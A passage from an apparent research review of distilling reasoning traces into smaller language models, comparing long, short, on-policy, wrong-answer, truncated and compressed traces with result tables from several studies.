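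*Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026) gives another counterexample, this one outside mathematics. The task is to decide whether one event in a text caused another, and small models tend to report causes that aren't there. Qwen2.5-1.5B made fewer of these errors the longer its training traces were. The researchers took the traces from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to avoid too large a gap between teacher and student.

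Results for newer students are mixed. The 3-billion-parameter model in *Ministral 3* became brittle and verbose after ordinary fine-tuning on short and long traces, with much repetition and some responses that never ended. The developers report no such failure for the two larger models. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Qwen3.5-9B did better when trained with full reasoning than with none, but it is larger than the students that usually have trouble with long traces. In the same paper, using a teacher with a larger thinking budget lowered the student's success rate from 41.5% to 24.4%, apparently because the additional thinking didn't appear in the visible text, so the student had less of the reasoning to learn from.

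### Why small students might struggle

The simplest explanation is that a small model may not have the capacity for both the exploration and the mathematics. The results by size fit this, but Li, Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics specialist, had a much smaller gap between long and short traces than the general model of the same size. Prior knowledge therefore matters as well as parameter count. The RL results are also evidence against a hard limit, since a 0.5-billion-parameter model could eventually benefit from long traces.

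*MI-Distillation* reports that long traces produce larger weight updates than short ones, and that these updates concentrate more in a few directions. The effect grows with the size of the student. One possible explanation is that a larger model learns a pattern common to many long traces, while a small one learns them more like unrelated examples, but the measurement alone isn't enough to confirm this.

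A different explanation is that errors build up over a long output. *D-COT* (2026) treats the chance of a correct answer as the product of each step's chance of being right. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 100-step solution succeeds about 37% of the time and a 500-step solution less than 1%. On this account, accuracy first rises with length, as the model breaks the problem into easier steps, and then falls, and the best length is shorter for a model that makes more errors per step.

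But the product leaves out the main purpose of a long trace, which is to find and fix mistakes. If each of n steps goes wrong with probability e, and the model later corrects a share c of its errors, the chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1 - e(1 - c)\bigr)^n$$

With a per-step error rate of e = 0.01, a 500-step trace has to correct 80% of its errors to match an unchecked 100-step solution. If it corrects 95%, it succeeds about 78% of the time. Extra length therefore helps only if the model's checks actually correct most of its errors; otherwise it lowers accuracy.

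Luo and colleagues found evidence of the second case. After fine-tuning on 8,000 long traces, the share of the Qwen models' responses with some reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. Reflective responses from the students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were about 2,000 tokens longer than their other responses. They also tested the models on 400 arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which require no choice of strategy. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B dropped by 30%, while its responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens.

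One of these expressions was (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60, which equals 11,440. The original Qwen2.5-3B solved it in a few lines. After training on 8,000 long traces, the model calculated 11,250 + 59 as 11,299 instead of 11,309. It then rechecked the sum repeatedly for more than 5,000 tokens, made the same error each time, marked it "Correct" and answered 11,430. After 64,000 traces, the model checked its steps in several ways and got the right answer. It seems to have learned the wording of verification before the skill.

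This explains the drop and the recovery better than limited capacity does, since a 7-billion-parameter model clearly has enough capacity for simple arithmetic. However, overly aggressive training could produce the same pattern.

The last explanation is a mismatch between teacher and student. Li, Yue and colleagues found that the tokens whose ranking changed most in fine-tuning were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A student trained on traces in an unfamiliar style may mostly learn the style and gain little in reasoning. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many pairs of teachers and students. DeepSeek-R1's traces often worked poorly for Qwen2.5-3B, and teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B. Small teachers didn't always work well either, since traces from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could be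 ineffective for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student.

The same paper found that teachers from distant families, such as gpt-oss, often gave worse results. But *Nemotron-Math* found that gpt-oss traces beat DeepSeek's by nearly 18 points for a Qwen3 student, so family is at best a rough guide to choosing a teacher.

*TraceForge* (2026) isolates style more directly. It keeps a strong teacher's answers but replaces the reasoning with traces in the style of the student's own model family. This added 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 on MBPP+, two tests of short programs, compared with using the teacher's own traces. Another comparison kept the answers identical and changed only the model that wrote the reasoning. Students scored 59.15 and 60.05 with the family-style traces, and 3.66 and 6.61 with the others. The gaps of more than 50 points suggest that the student trained on the other traces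 had largely stopped producing usable code, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to the usual effect of style.

### On-policy distillation

Changing the style doesn't remove the other mismatch, which is that the student continues the teacher's text in training but its own text in use. Lu (2025) points out in *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from Thinking Machines Lab, that when the student makes an early mistake the teacher would never make, it ends up in a situation its training didn't cover. It is then likely to make more mistakes, and the problem gets worse as the output gets longer.

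On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text:

1. The student writes a solution to the problem.
2. The teacher reads it and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Training makes tokens that the teacher finds unlikely less probable, and tokens that it favours more probable.

The usual measure is the reverse KL divergence, an average over the student's tokens of

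$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the student writes a token that it gave a probability of 60% and the teacher gave 5%, the penalty is log(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5. Training then lowers the student's probability for that token, whereas SFT would raise it if the token appeared in a teacher's trace. If the teacher had given the token 90%, the penalty would be about −0.4, which acts as a small reward.

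Lu compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a strong player grade each of your own moves.

The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which closed models often don't provide. It is also easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens. *SimpleOPD* (2026) works with models that divide text differently by comparing only tokens that cover identical stretches of text. It transfers reasoning from SU-01, a model that writes very long traces, to students with shorter context limits. The student writes the training traces, so the teacher's traces don't have to fit in the student's context window. Students from several model families improved without fine-tuning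 on the teacher's traces, and moderately lengthening the training responses helped further.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found that as the student's text gets longer, the teacher's predictions become less confident and distinguish less clearly between good and bad tokens. This is again a mismatch problem, since the teacher must judge text unlike its own. Their fix adds a reward for tokens after which the teacher becomes more confident. For a 7-billion-parameter student, it raised the average score on six mathematics and programming tests by 2.57 points over standard on-policy distillation. On AIME 2026, with responses of up to 39,000 tokens, the gain was 4.92 points.

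Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance*, identify a different weakness, which is that at about 30% of high-loss tokens the two models were only wording the same thing differently. Ignoring those tokens raised average accuracy only from 47.8% to 48.2%. Adding guidance over several upcoming tokens, at points where the reasoning itself diverged, raised it to 52.2%. The full method improved the AIME24 score from 60.0% to 63.3% (one more problem) and the AIME25 score from 46.7% to 53.3% (two more problems).

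These gains are measured against standard on-policy distillation, so they don't show how much better on-policy distillation is than fine-tuning on a teacher's long traces, or whether it would help the smallest students. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the approaches and reports the best results from a combination in which the student writes a trace, the larger teacher condenses it, and the student learns from the shorter version.

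*Ministral 3* uses a less radical remedy for its 3-billion-parameter model, training it to match a larger reasoning model's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only predicting the token in the trace. This reduced the verbosity and made the later RL more stable. Learning from the teacher's full probabilities can therefore help a small student even without on-policy training.

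## What students learn from a long trace: length, structure or correctness

Long traces from a good teacher have many tokens, a pattern of exploring and checking, and mostly correct steps. Any of these could help a student. To find out which do, researchers have damaged one property while preserving the others, or compared traces that differ mainly in one. The results are strong evidence that length alone doesn't explain the benefit. They also favour structure over correctness, though less clearly than some of the papers suggest.

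### Wrong steps and broken order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, which raised Qwen's AIME24 score from 16.7% to 56.7%. Updating fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well, so they suspected that the model was learning a way of reasoning more than new mathematics.

They tested the idea on a smaller set of 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. In some versions they changed the content of the steps, by randomising digits or removing words such as "wait". In others they changed how the steps fitted together. A language model split each trace wherever QwQ checked its work, backtracked or changed direction, and they then shuffled steps, deleted them or inserted steps that didn't belong. They did not change the written-out solution after each trace. They also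 trained one student only on traces with wrong final answers.

| Training traces | MATH500 | AIME24 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct, unchanged | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
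| A third of steps shuffled | 85.6 | 33.3 | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| Steps inserted throughout | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 |

(The paper gives the original model's average as 56.7, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.)

Shuffling is the cleanest test of length, because a shuffled trace has the same text as the original in a different order. Training on traces in their proper order raised the average score by 12 points, while training on fully shuffled traces raised it by 2. Deleting two thirds of the steps gave a similar result. The student trained on those shortened traces wrote nine times as many tokens as it did before training and used reasoning keywords 45 times as often, but its average score of 53.5 was no better.

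Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content has little effect, but their results support a weaker claim. Shuffling, deleting or inserting a third of the steps lowered scores by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as training on wrong answers did. Differences of that size may also be noise, since removing 20% of the keywords hurt more than removing half of them. The worst result in the table came from training on damaged content.

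Students cope with 70% random digits but not with 100%, probably because random errors don't favour any one wrong digit. When 70% of digits are randomised, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched and 7% by chance), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that learns these probabilities still ranks the right digit first. When every digit is randomised, all ten are equally likely, so the student can't learn which is right. The experiment shows that students tolerate random mistakes, but a teacher that made the same mistake every time could do much more harm.

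### Training on wrong answers

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* uses the mistakes a teacher naturally makes. The researchers had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, with its thinking mode off, and sorted the traces by final answer. That gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. They trained a separate copy of each student on each set and averaged the scores over five mathematics tests:

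| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

The Qwen students kept nearly all of the gain when every training trace ended in a wrong answer, and the Llama student kept about four fifths of it. Outside mathematics, on general knowledge, science and code, the two versions of each student averaged within 1.6 points of each other.

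These traces average only about 1,300 tokens, so by most definitions they are short. The researchers repeated the test with traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, which run to about 9,000 tokens. The 4-billion-parameter student then scored 46.5 with correct traces and 44.4 with wrong ones, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 20.9 and 20.4. The finding therefore seems to hold for long traces too, with a slightly larger gap for the bigger student. (The smaller student did worse with the long traces than with the short ones, a familiar result at that size.)

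The researchers propose the behavioural hypothesis that distillation mainly teaches a student to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. As further evidence, they tested the students on their own training problems, where a student that had memorised wrong answers should have got worse. Qwen3-4B-Base instead rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong solutions to those problems, almost as high as the 36.4% it reached with correct ones.

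There are three reasons to be careful with this result. The most important is that many of the wrong traces are nearly right. One published example asks for the product 8/4 · 12/8 · … · 2008/2004, which is 502. The wrong trace writes out the factors properly and identifies that almost all of them cancel, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2. A student can still learn a lot from this trace. The paper limits its conclusion to local errors of this kind, as opposed to incoherent reasoning.

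The wrong traces also come disproportionately from harder problems, which a teacher gets wrong more often. Hard problems usually make better training data, which could hide some of the harm from the errors. Pairing one correct and one wrong trace for each problem would separate the two effects, but the researchers sorted the whole pool at once.

Finally, part of the gain comes from learning to finish with a clearly marked answer, which has little to do with reasoning. Students can learn this just as well from wrong traces as from correct ones. Before training, the two Qwen3 students scored 14.4% and 16.2% on GPQA Diamond, worse than guessing, so they must often have failed to give an answer that could be scored.

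### What this means for answer checking

Even with those reservations, checking final answers looks less valuable than its near-universal use suggests. OpenThoughts found no clear benefit for its 7-billion-parameter student, and in the *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) experiments, unfiltered traces gave better results than only those with correct answers. But *Stepwise-Querying* also cites a counterexample from Lippmann and Yang (2025), who found that training on traces with wrong answers improved on the base model, but training on the correct versions did better.

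Wrong traces may be most useful where correct ones are scarce, as they are for hard problems. In the behavioural hypothesis study, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4% on average after training on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% when the training set also included five wrong traces for every correct one. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. The larger set also had six times as much data, so we can't tell how much better 2,560 additional correct traces would have been.

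Training on traces with correct answers can still harm the student. Lee and colleagues found that training on correct traces written by a generator that had been shown the answer lowered the student's MATH500 score by 16.2 points. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Telling the generator to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss. A trace that tries to derive the answer and gets it wrong may well be a better training example than one that starts from the correct answer and adds an argument afterwards.

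Students also don't reliably learn a teacher's step-by-step accuracy. In the medical audit in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, distillation raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 66.8% to 73.6%, but the share of wrong steps also rose, from 31.2% to 45.5%. Only 17.3% of the steps in the teacher's own answers were wrong. About 4% of the training traces had been written with the answer already visible, and in the main comparison these explained about a quarter of the increase in errors. Wrong steps may not matter for a contest score, but they matter a great deal if a doctor is going to read the reasoning.

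### Few problems, or problems the student already solves

If students learn a way of working, they shouldn't need many different problems to learn it. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* tests this with a fixed total of about 64,000 attempts, ranging from 128 attempts at each of 500 problems to four at each of 16,000, and keeps only the correct traces. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.8 at both extremes. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 28.0 with 500 problems and 26.8 with 16,000, and the other two students' scores changed by no more than 0.3 points. This fits the OpenThoughts result that 16 answers to one question work nearly as well as answers to 16 questions.

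They then took away new problems altogether. Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base attempted a collection of about 17,000 problems eight times each, and the researchers kept only those that a model got right at least seven times. That left 444 problems for the smaller model and 643 for the larger. Each student trained on many traces for its own easy set and improved about as much as it did from 3,000 random problems. (The paper plots these results without listing the scores.)

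If a student already solves a problem, training on it must help in some way other than teaching the answer. Another of the paper's measurements suggests that the student mostly becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 62.8% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, but a single attempt succeeded only 19.1% of the time. Training on correct traces raised these figures to 69.6% and 42.8%. Training on science questions raised the model's mathematics average to 44.6, slightly higher than training on mathematics did, which is hard to explain if the student was mainly learning mathematical facts.

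These results are hard to reconcile with the evidence that hard problems are better training data. Pei and colleagues found that a student trained on difficult problems beat one trained on the same number of simple ones by 11.5 points. But the two experiments made different comparisons. The one here compared easy sets with random problems rather than difficult ones, and its traces were short, with little exploration at any difficulty. A reasoning model has little need to try a second approach on an easy problem. Hard problems may therefore be useful mainly because of the traces the teacher writes for them, and less because of the mathematics in them. That would explain the difference in results, but nobody has tested it directly.

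### Branching and length

Li, Xi and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b as teachers, using the same problems for both and traces that all end in the right answer. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the three Qwen students scored about 5 points higher when trained on the gpt-oss traces, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 21 points higher (50.5% against 29.5%). Neither more training nor a higher limit on output length closed the gap.

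The training loss showed the opposite pattern, settling at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. The DeepSeek average is lower because those traces contain more routine text that a student can predict almost perfectly. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in the DeepSeek traces and "Thus" and "yields" in the gpt-oss traces. The losses on these words were much closer, at 1.53 for DeepSeek and 1.78 for gpt-oss.

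A separate experiment suggests that students need to train hard on exactly such unlikely tokens. Some researchers recommend replacing the usual loss for each token, −log p, with plain −p, where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's token. The two gradients differ by a factor:

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p)$$

The factor is about 1.1 for a token to which the student gave 90% probability and 100 for one to which it gave 1%, so the plain version gives surprising tokens almost no weight. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, the plain version raised scores by 8 to 15 points when students trained on solutions of about 400 tokens, where a surprising token is often just an unusual word choice. On the 9,000-token traces, it lowered scores by 5 to 29 points. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell the most, from 46.4 to 17.0, while its responses doubled in length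 to about 29,000 tokens. It had apparently not learned when to change approach or when to stop.

Li, Xi and colleagues had a language model label every step in 100 traces from each teacher, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, to compare their structure. The DeepSeek traces averaged 260 steps and the gpt-oss traces 113. A third of the DeepSeek steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal directly with another, without working out the first, 53% of the time, while gpt-oss did so 34% of the time. Students picked up this habit from their teacher. Checking and backtracking together made up less than 5% of the steps in either teacher's traces.

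The traces with more exploration made worse training data, and much of that exploration consisted of ideas that the model never followed up. The usual description of long traces as a mixture of exploring and checking is therefore too simple.

If branching is the problem, removing the worst cases should help. The researchers ranked the DeepSeek traces by the share of steps containing words like "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", then retrained students without the top or bottom fifth. As a control for length, they also removed the longest fifth:

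| Student and output limit | All traces | Without the most branching 20% | Without the least branching 20% | Without the longest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32K | 57.4 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32K | 49.5 | 51.2 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 96K | 54.9 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 48.4 |

In every row, removing the traces with the most branching helped, while removing the longest ones hurt. The two filters remove largely different traces. For Qwen3-8B, the half of the data with the least branching gave 59.6, better than the full set.

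Removing the longest traces, like capping tokens, mostly removes solutions to hard problems, so the resulting drop in performance doesn't prove that students learn anything from length itself. When researchers instead kept every problem and chose the shortest of ten QwQ-32B traces for each, the student did no worse.

Branching also explains only part of the difference between the teachers. At the 32K limit, the best keyword filter recovered 2.2 of the 5.3 points that separated the two versions of Qwen3-8B, and 1.8 of the 5.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Keywords are a crude measure of branching and may miss a lot of it, but the teachers probably differ in other useful ways too.

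### Extra tokens with the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, study model outputs rather than training data, but their method isolates length unusually well. They sampled 25 models many times on the same questions, then paired shorter and longer traces from the same model. The longer trace in each pair was at least 1.5 times as long and followed the same plan, as judged by a language model.

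The correlation between trace length and accuracy depends heavily on whether the traces being compared follow the same plan. Across unmatched traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, the correlation was −0.25, because the model writes more when it has difficulty. Among pairs with the same plan, it almost disappeared.

On MATH500, the longer trace was only 0.5 points less accurate for 13 independently trained reasoning models, but 1.9 points more accurate for five of DeepSeek's distilled models. Models that other groups trained from the same base, with the same teacher and recipe, showed no such benefit, so it seems specific to the weights DeepSeek released. Models without reasoning training showed no clear effect on MATH500, though some improved on the easier GSM8K, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points.

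Wang and Reid then examined what the extra tokens contained. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer trace won than when it lost, but checking a step or substituting an answer back into the problem was more common in the wins, most clearly for the DeepSeek models. In another test, they padded concise reasoning with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to that of the concise version, while real reasoning of similar length scored 2 to 25 points higher on all six models tested. Gandhi and colleagues found a similar result in training, where placeholder tokens of equal length did not help Llama.

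Because the design compares two traces with the same plan, it can't measure the value of trying a different plan. It also can't show what a student would learn from either trace, since a check that changes nothing in one answer might still be a good example of how to check.

### Leaving out the middle

Perhaps students don't need the whole trace. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, treated each paragraph as a step, kept the first 100 and last 100 steps of every trace in s1K-1.1, and dropped whatever lay between. For 100,000 traces from OpenThoughts they kept 200 at each end. Only the longer traces lose anything under this rule, and the cut removes about 20% of all tokens. The scores are averages over AIME24, GPQA Diamond and MATH500:

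| Student and data | Full trace | Both ends | Beginning only | End only | Random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, s1K-1.1 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, s1K-1.1 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenThoughts | 65.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, OpenThoughts | 59.0 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 57.5 |

Keeping both ends of the trace did slightly better than keeping all of it. The gains are small, and for the 32-billion-parameter student nearly all of the gain comes from four more correct answers in 90 attempts at AIME problems, so it's safer to conclude that the middle wasn't needed than that removing it helps. Keeping only the beginning, much as Zyphra's trimming does, was worse than keeping both ends in all four rows. Having a language model rewrite the steps more briefly did far worse.

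Weaker students gained little or nothing. Llama-3.2-3B's average didn't change, and the small s1K-1.1 set improved only models that had fairly strong general scores before training. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a student must be able to fill the gap itself.

The idea also worked with RL and on-policy distillation. In both cases, the researchers kept the middle 20% of the student's own trace but excluded it from the update. Qwen3-1.7B improved by 1.2 points with RL and 2.2 with on-policy distillation. The untuned base model improved by 8.7 points with RL, mostly on MATH500, where it had started far lower.

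These results seem to contradict Li, Cao and colleagues, who found that deleting steps ruins a trace and argued that students need examples of dead ends and recoveries. Many of those are in the middle. But when language models labelled the steps in s1K-1.1, backtracking made up 5% of the beginning, 14% of the middle and 13% of the end, so training on both ends still gives a student plenty of examples.

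How the steps are removed also matters. Cutting the middle out of a 300-step trace leaves a single break, with 100 connected steps on each side. Keeping 200 of the 300 steps at random breaks about a third of the links between neighbouring steps. Random selection lowered the score in all four of Hwang and colleagues' comparisons, in line with the earlier result. The lightest deletion in the earlier experiment, a third of the steps, lowered the average score by 4 points, but that drop came from five AIME problems, and the MATH500 score fell by only one point.

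How much of a trace can be removed without hurting the student probably also depends on which model wrote it. When Li, Xi and colleagues deleted a random 10% of steps, students trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces performed about the same and sometimes better, while students trained on gpt-oss-120b traces clearly got worse. The s1K-1.1 traces come from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have had more removable steps than usual. Hwang and colleagues didn't test their cut on gpt-oss traces, where long chains of deduction leave fewer steps that a student could do without.

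## Training on compressed, truncated or summarised traces

Removing the middle of a trace, as Hwang and colleagues did, saves about a fifth of its tokens. Other groups have tried to remove much more, by having a language model rewrite the trace, by deleting its less important words or steps, or by keeping only its beginning. Large cuts usually reduce accuracy somewhat, most of all in mathematics. Summaries of a teacher model's reasoning lose even more detail, but they can still help a student model considerably when the full traces aren't public.

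### Rewriting long traces as short ones

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, ran the broadest test of rewriting. They had two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and gpt-oss-120b, answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense, and kept about 283,000 correct traces from each. Two other models then rewrote every trace. The prompt asked for a shorter version with the essential steps, the key insights and the final answer. The compression ratios, measured in characters, were:

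| Teacher | Rewriting model | Average length after rewriting | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Llama-3.3-70B | 1,008 characters | 0.142 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Ministral-3-14B | 613 | 0.086 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.3-70B | 793 | 0.210 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Ministral-3-14B | 554 | 0.147 |

The ratios are higher for gpt-oss because its original traces were about half as long. After rewriting, most traces had between 100 and 350 tokens, which is short by any usual definition.

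The researchers trained four students for one pass over each set. They updated either all of a student's weights or, with a method called LoRA, only a small number of added ones. Together with six runs on bare answers, this made 48 runs. The scores below are for students with all weights updated, averaged over all test questions:

| Student | Teacher | Full traces | Rewritten by Llama | Rewritten by Ministral |
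|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | gpt-oss | 57.7 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss | 75.4 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss | 86.6 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss | 84.4 | 77.6 | 76.7 |

Full traces gave better results in every comparison, including the six with LoRA. gpt-oss-120b, acting as a judge, rated 98% of the rewritten Qwen traces as faithful to the originals, which is evidence against the explanation that rewriting introduced mistakes. But the judge's instructions allowed the rewriting to leave out redundant exploration, so a trace could pass and still lack something a student model needs.

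Compression lowered accuracy, but it also cut the training tokens to between 12% and 30% of the original number and made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster. The students' reasoning was also 3 to 19 times shorter when they answered questions. With the Qwen teacher, for example, the 9-billion-parameter student averaged 1,814 tokens per answer after training on full traces and about 230 after training on either rewritten set.

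The training times don't include the time spent rewriting the traces. Updating all the weights of that student took 26.7 GPU-hours with full traces and 4.1 with the Llama-rewritten ones, but the rewriting had already taken 66.5 GPU-hours. It would take three such students for the training time saved to cover the rewriting. Ministral rewrote the same traces in 9.2 GPU-hours, so using it saved time overall with the first student. A model that serves many users would save far more compute through its shorter answers than through faster training.

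Training on the full traces also took more compute, because one pass over them contains three to nine times as many tokens as one pass over the rewritten ones. Griot and colleagues didn't test whether several passes over the rewritten traces would close the gap.

### Bare answers and truncated traces

A rewritten trace might help only because it is cheap to learn, in which case any text of the same length would do. To check, Griot and colleagues cut each full Qwen trace to the token count of its Ministral version and kept the final answer. They also trained students on answers with no reasoning at all. These are the LoRA results for the 9-billion-parameter student:

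| Training data | All tests | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 86.2 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Rewritten by Llama | 83.0 | 90.4 | 92.8 |
| Rewritten by Ministral | 81.5 | 88.9 | 93.2 |
| Truncated traces | 82.6 | 61.2 | 93.8 |
| Answers only | 78.1 | 31.9 | 91.1 |

The overall score is misleading here, because truncating the traces scored slightly higher overall than having Ministral rewrite them but did much worse in mathematics. Truncation lowered the student's mathematics score by 33 points, while Ministral's rewriting lowered it by 5. The same happened with the 20-billion-parameter student, where truncation beat Ministral's rewriting by 1.5 points overall but scored 45.3% in mathematics, compared with 87.8% for rewriting.

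A likely reason is that the cut came before the mathematics began. Ministral's versions average 117 tokens on GSM8K and 185 on AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Jin and colleagues found that a teacher usually spends its first 100 tokens restating the problem, so many of the truncated traces were probably just a restatement followed by the answer. Zyphra's trimming for ZAYA1-8B also joins the start of a trace to its answer, but it keeps thousands of tokens before the answer.

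Science scores barely fell even when the student model's training data contained no reasoning. Most of the science questions are multiple-choice and apparently depend more on knowledge than on step-by-step reasoning. Almost any form of compression will therefore look harmless on a test set made up mainly of such questions.

The answer-only runs that updated all weights did much worse, but they provide little evidence about the value of reasoning. The 0.8-billion-parameter student scored 0.1% because it had not learned when to stop, so nearly every response ran to the length limit.

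These results provide little evidence about the hardest problems. About 90% of the Qwen traces come from two multiple-choice sets, AQUA-RAT and the medical collection MedMCQA, and the mathematics tests are at school level. The hardest questions, from GPQA Diamond, supplied only 135 training traces and were not used for testing. The student models could also generate at most 8,192 tokens per answer.

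Llama-3.1-8B, trained with LoRA on full Qwen traces, hit that limit on 15% of questions and scored 45.8% in mathematics, compared with 58.1% after training on the Llama-rewritten traces. With the shorter traces from gpt-oss, it hit the limit less often and scored higher after training on full traces (69.0%) than on rewritten ones (63.2%). A limit of this size would favour compression even more on contest problems, where full solutions are much longer.

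### Compression and small students

The 0.8-billion-parameter student scored higher when trained on full traces than on either of the two compressed rewrites. This held for both teachers and both training methods, with a lead of 2 to 6 points over the better rewrite. In mathematics the lead was 8 to 17 points, even though earlier work in that subject had found that small students learn best from short traces.

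Griot and colleagues suggest that a small student gains less from a teacher's full exploration. Their evidence is that the gap under LoRA was narrowest at 0.8 billion parameters. This was true with the Qwen teacher (2.2 points), but with the gpt-oss teacher the gap at that size was 5.9 points, wider than the 3.7 points for the 9-billion-parameter student.

Several differences could reconcile this result with that of Li, Yue and colleagues, who found that students of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces:

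- **Trace length.** On the two largest question sets, the full gpt-oss traces average only about 1,100 tokens with their answers, and the Qwen ones 2,000 to 3,400. Some of these "full" traces would count as short elsewhere. The small student also did better with the gpt-oss traces (57.7%) than with the longer Qwen ones (53.2%), although the teachers differ in more than length.
- **Amount of data.** The earlier study used 7,500 problems, while this one used 283,000 traces. Luo and colleagues found that a few thousand long traces can harm a small student and that a larger set can repair much of the damage.
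- **Starting model.** The earlier students were instruction-tuned, while the 0.8-billion-parameter student was a base model with less to lose.
- **Kind of short trace.** A model that solves a problem briefly usually writes out its calculations, whereas a model that condenses someone else's solution may drop them.

No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. Length seems the most important, because a student that learns well from 1,100-token traces may still struggle with 10,000-token ones. If so, very small students need traces long enough to include every calculation but short enough to learn from.

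### Which words and steps a student can do without

Rewriting changes a trace's wording, order and length at once. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these changes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 short traces from NaturalReasoning, a collection of questions from many fields, and on a smaller number of long traces from LIMO, a set of hard mathematics problems. They shortened the traces from each source in two ways.

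The deletion methods scored every word or step for importance and removed the lowest-ranked. One score came from LLMLingua-2, a model that predicts which words a reader needs. The other two were entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model's predictions are, and surprisal, which measures how improbable the model rates the actual text.

For rewriting, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash four sets of instructions, from only trimming redundant words to discarding the teacher's structure and filling in a fixed template. These are the mathematics scores when the target was to keep half of each trace:

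| Method | Short-trace set | Long-trace set |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 67.1 | 27.1 |
| Delete steps, LLMLingua-2 | 50.1 | 27.2 |
| Delete steps, entropy | 46.5 | 25.9 |
| Delete steps, surprisal | 45.0 | 27.1 |
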